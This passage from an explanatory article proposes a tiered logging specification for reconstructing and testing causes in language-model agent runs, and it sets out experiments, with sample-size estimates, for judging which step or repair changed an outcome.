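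These results are about a chain with known probabilities, and real agents may behave differently. Mahale published a plan to test, on a live system, whether the steps that stand out in ordinary observability data also have the largest causal effects. The experiment would have ranked steps by duration, by tokens written and by whether they were the final action. Mahale did not run it because no suitable system was available.

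### What the log would have to hold

Mahale derives a specification for logs from the calculations above. It has twelve requirements, numbered R1 to R12, in cumulative levels:

| Level | Possible use | Required contents |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | monitor the system as a whole | the technical documentation and logs required by the AI Act, in whatever detail the provider chooses |
| L1 | reconstruct one decision | the order of steps and where each got its input (R1); the type of each step (R2); inputs and outputs, or their hashes with the text stored elsewhere (R3); a fixed scoring rule that uses no AI model (R4) |
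| L2 | change one step and hold the rest fixed | a key for every random draw (R5); the probabilities at each draw (R6); versions of the model, software and hardware (R7); which tools are safe to run again (R8); the outside data each tool read, and when (R9) |
| L3 | defend the result against a challenge | logs kept as long as the technical documentation (R10); a shared identifier across companies and a list of who holds which part (R11); effects with their signs, and a count of cases where a ratio is undefined (R12) |

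R5 is the requirement that separates the two total effects. The key may depend only on the run, the step and the repetition number, so that the original and changed runs receive the same random draws. According to Mahale, meeting this requirement takes no extra work when developers design a system, but it is impossible to add later. A company that rents its model can't meet it alone, because the provider's software makes the draws.

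R6 is the most expensive. After a change, the model reads a different text and gives different probabilities to the next token, so the same random draw may select a different one. If *p* and *q* are the two sets of probabilities, the highest achievable chance that both runs select the same token is

1 − ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|.

When the sum, including its factor of ½, equals 0.18, the best method makes the two runs choose the same token 82% of the time, but the software needs both sets of probabilities. Reusing the random number did worse in Mahale's tests, where agreement was 63% in one test with a vocabulary of 32 tokens and fell to 0.4% with 100,000. Those tests used artificial probabilities and no language model, so the figures may not carry over to real systems. Even at 82% per token, ten tokens in a row would match only about 14% of the time, which suggests that it is hard to hold the rest of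 a run fixed.

The shop could meet most of L1 by recording full text and giving every refund a definite test of success, such as the correct amount under the current policy. To meet L2, it would probably have to run its own models. According to Mahale, the specification makes causal analysis possible but does not guarantee that the analysis will be accurate. No provider has tried to comply with the specification.

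### What would settle the dispute

More experiments won't settle which of several valid causes deserves the name, because that depends on what people want to know. Once they have chosen a question, the evidence they need is fairly clear:

| Question | Experiment |
|---|---|
| Does this correction help? | compare it with an unchanged restart at the same step |
| Did the choice of step help, or the advice? | try the suspicious step and a random step, each with and without the advice |
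| Where did the outcome become fixed? | let the agents decide again from each step in turn |
| What difference did this step make in this run? | change the step and reuse the later random draws |
| Will the repair prevent future mistakes? | assign new requests at random to the old and the repaired system |

Detecting small differences requires many continuations. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 40% to 50% at the usual 5% significance level, an experiment needs about 385 continuations with the correction and another 385 with the placebo. If the correction changes nearly every outcome, 20 of each may be enough.

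Researchers also need to test the attribution methods on live language-model agents, in runs where they have planted the causes. Pakhomov and Nijkamp would accept a method that doesn't need a new experiment for every failure, if its developers have validated it on representative runs where interventions confirmed the causes. The test runs should include causes that cancel each other out, causes that are each sufficient on their own, and steps that have no effect, because simple methods go wrong in these cases. *ReplayRCA* nearly meets the required standard of control, with its placebo and verified restarts, but it scores repairs and uses a single simulated environment.

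The shop could test its repair more directly by randomly assigning 1,000 refund requests to the current system and 1,000 to a copy without the old policy, with an employee checking every amount before payment. Suppose the employee finds ten refunds based on the old rule, all from the current system. If deleting the policy made no difference, the chance of all ten falling in that group would be about one in 1,000.
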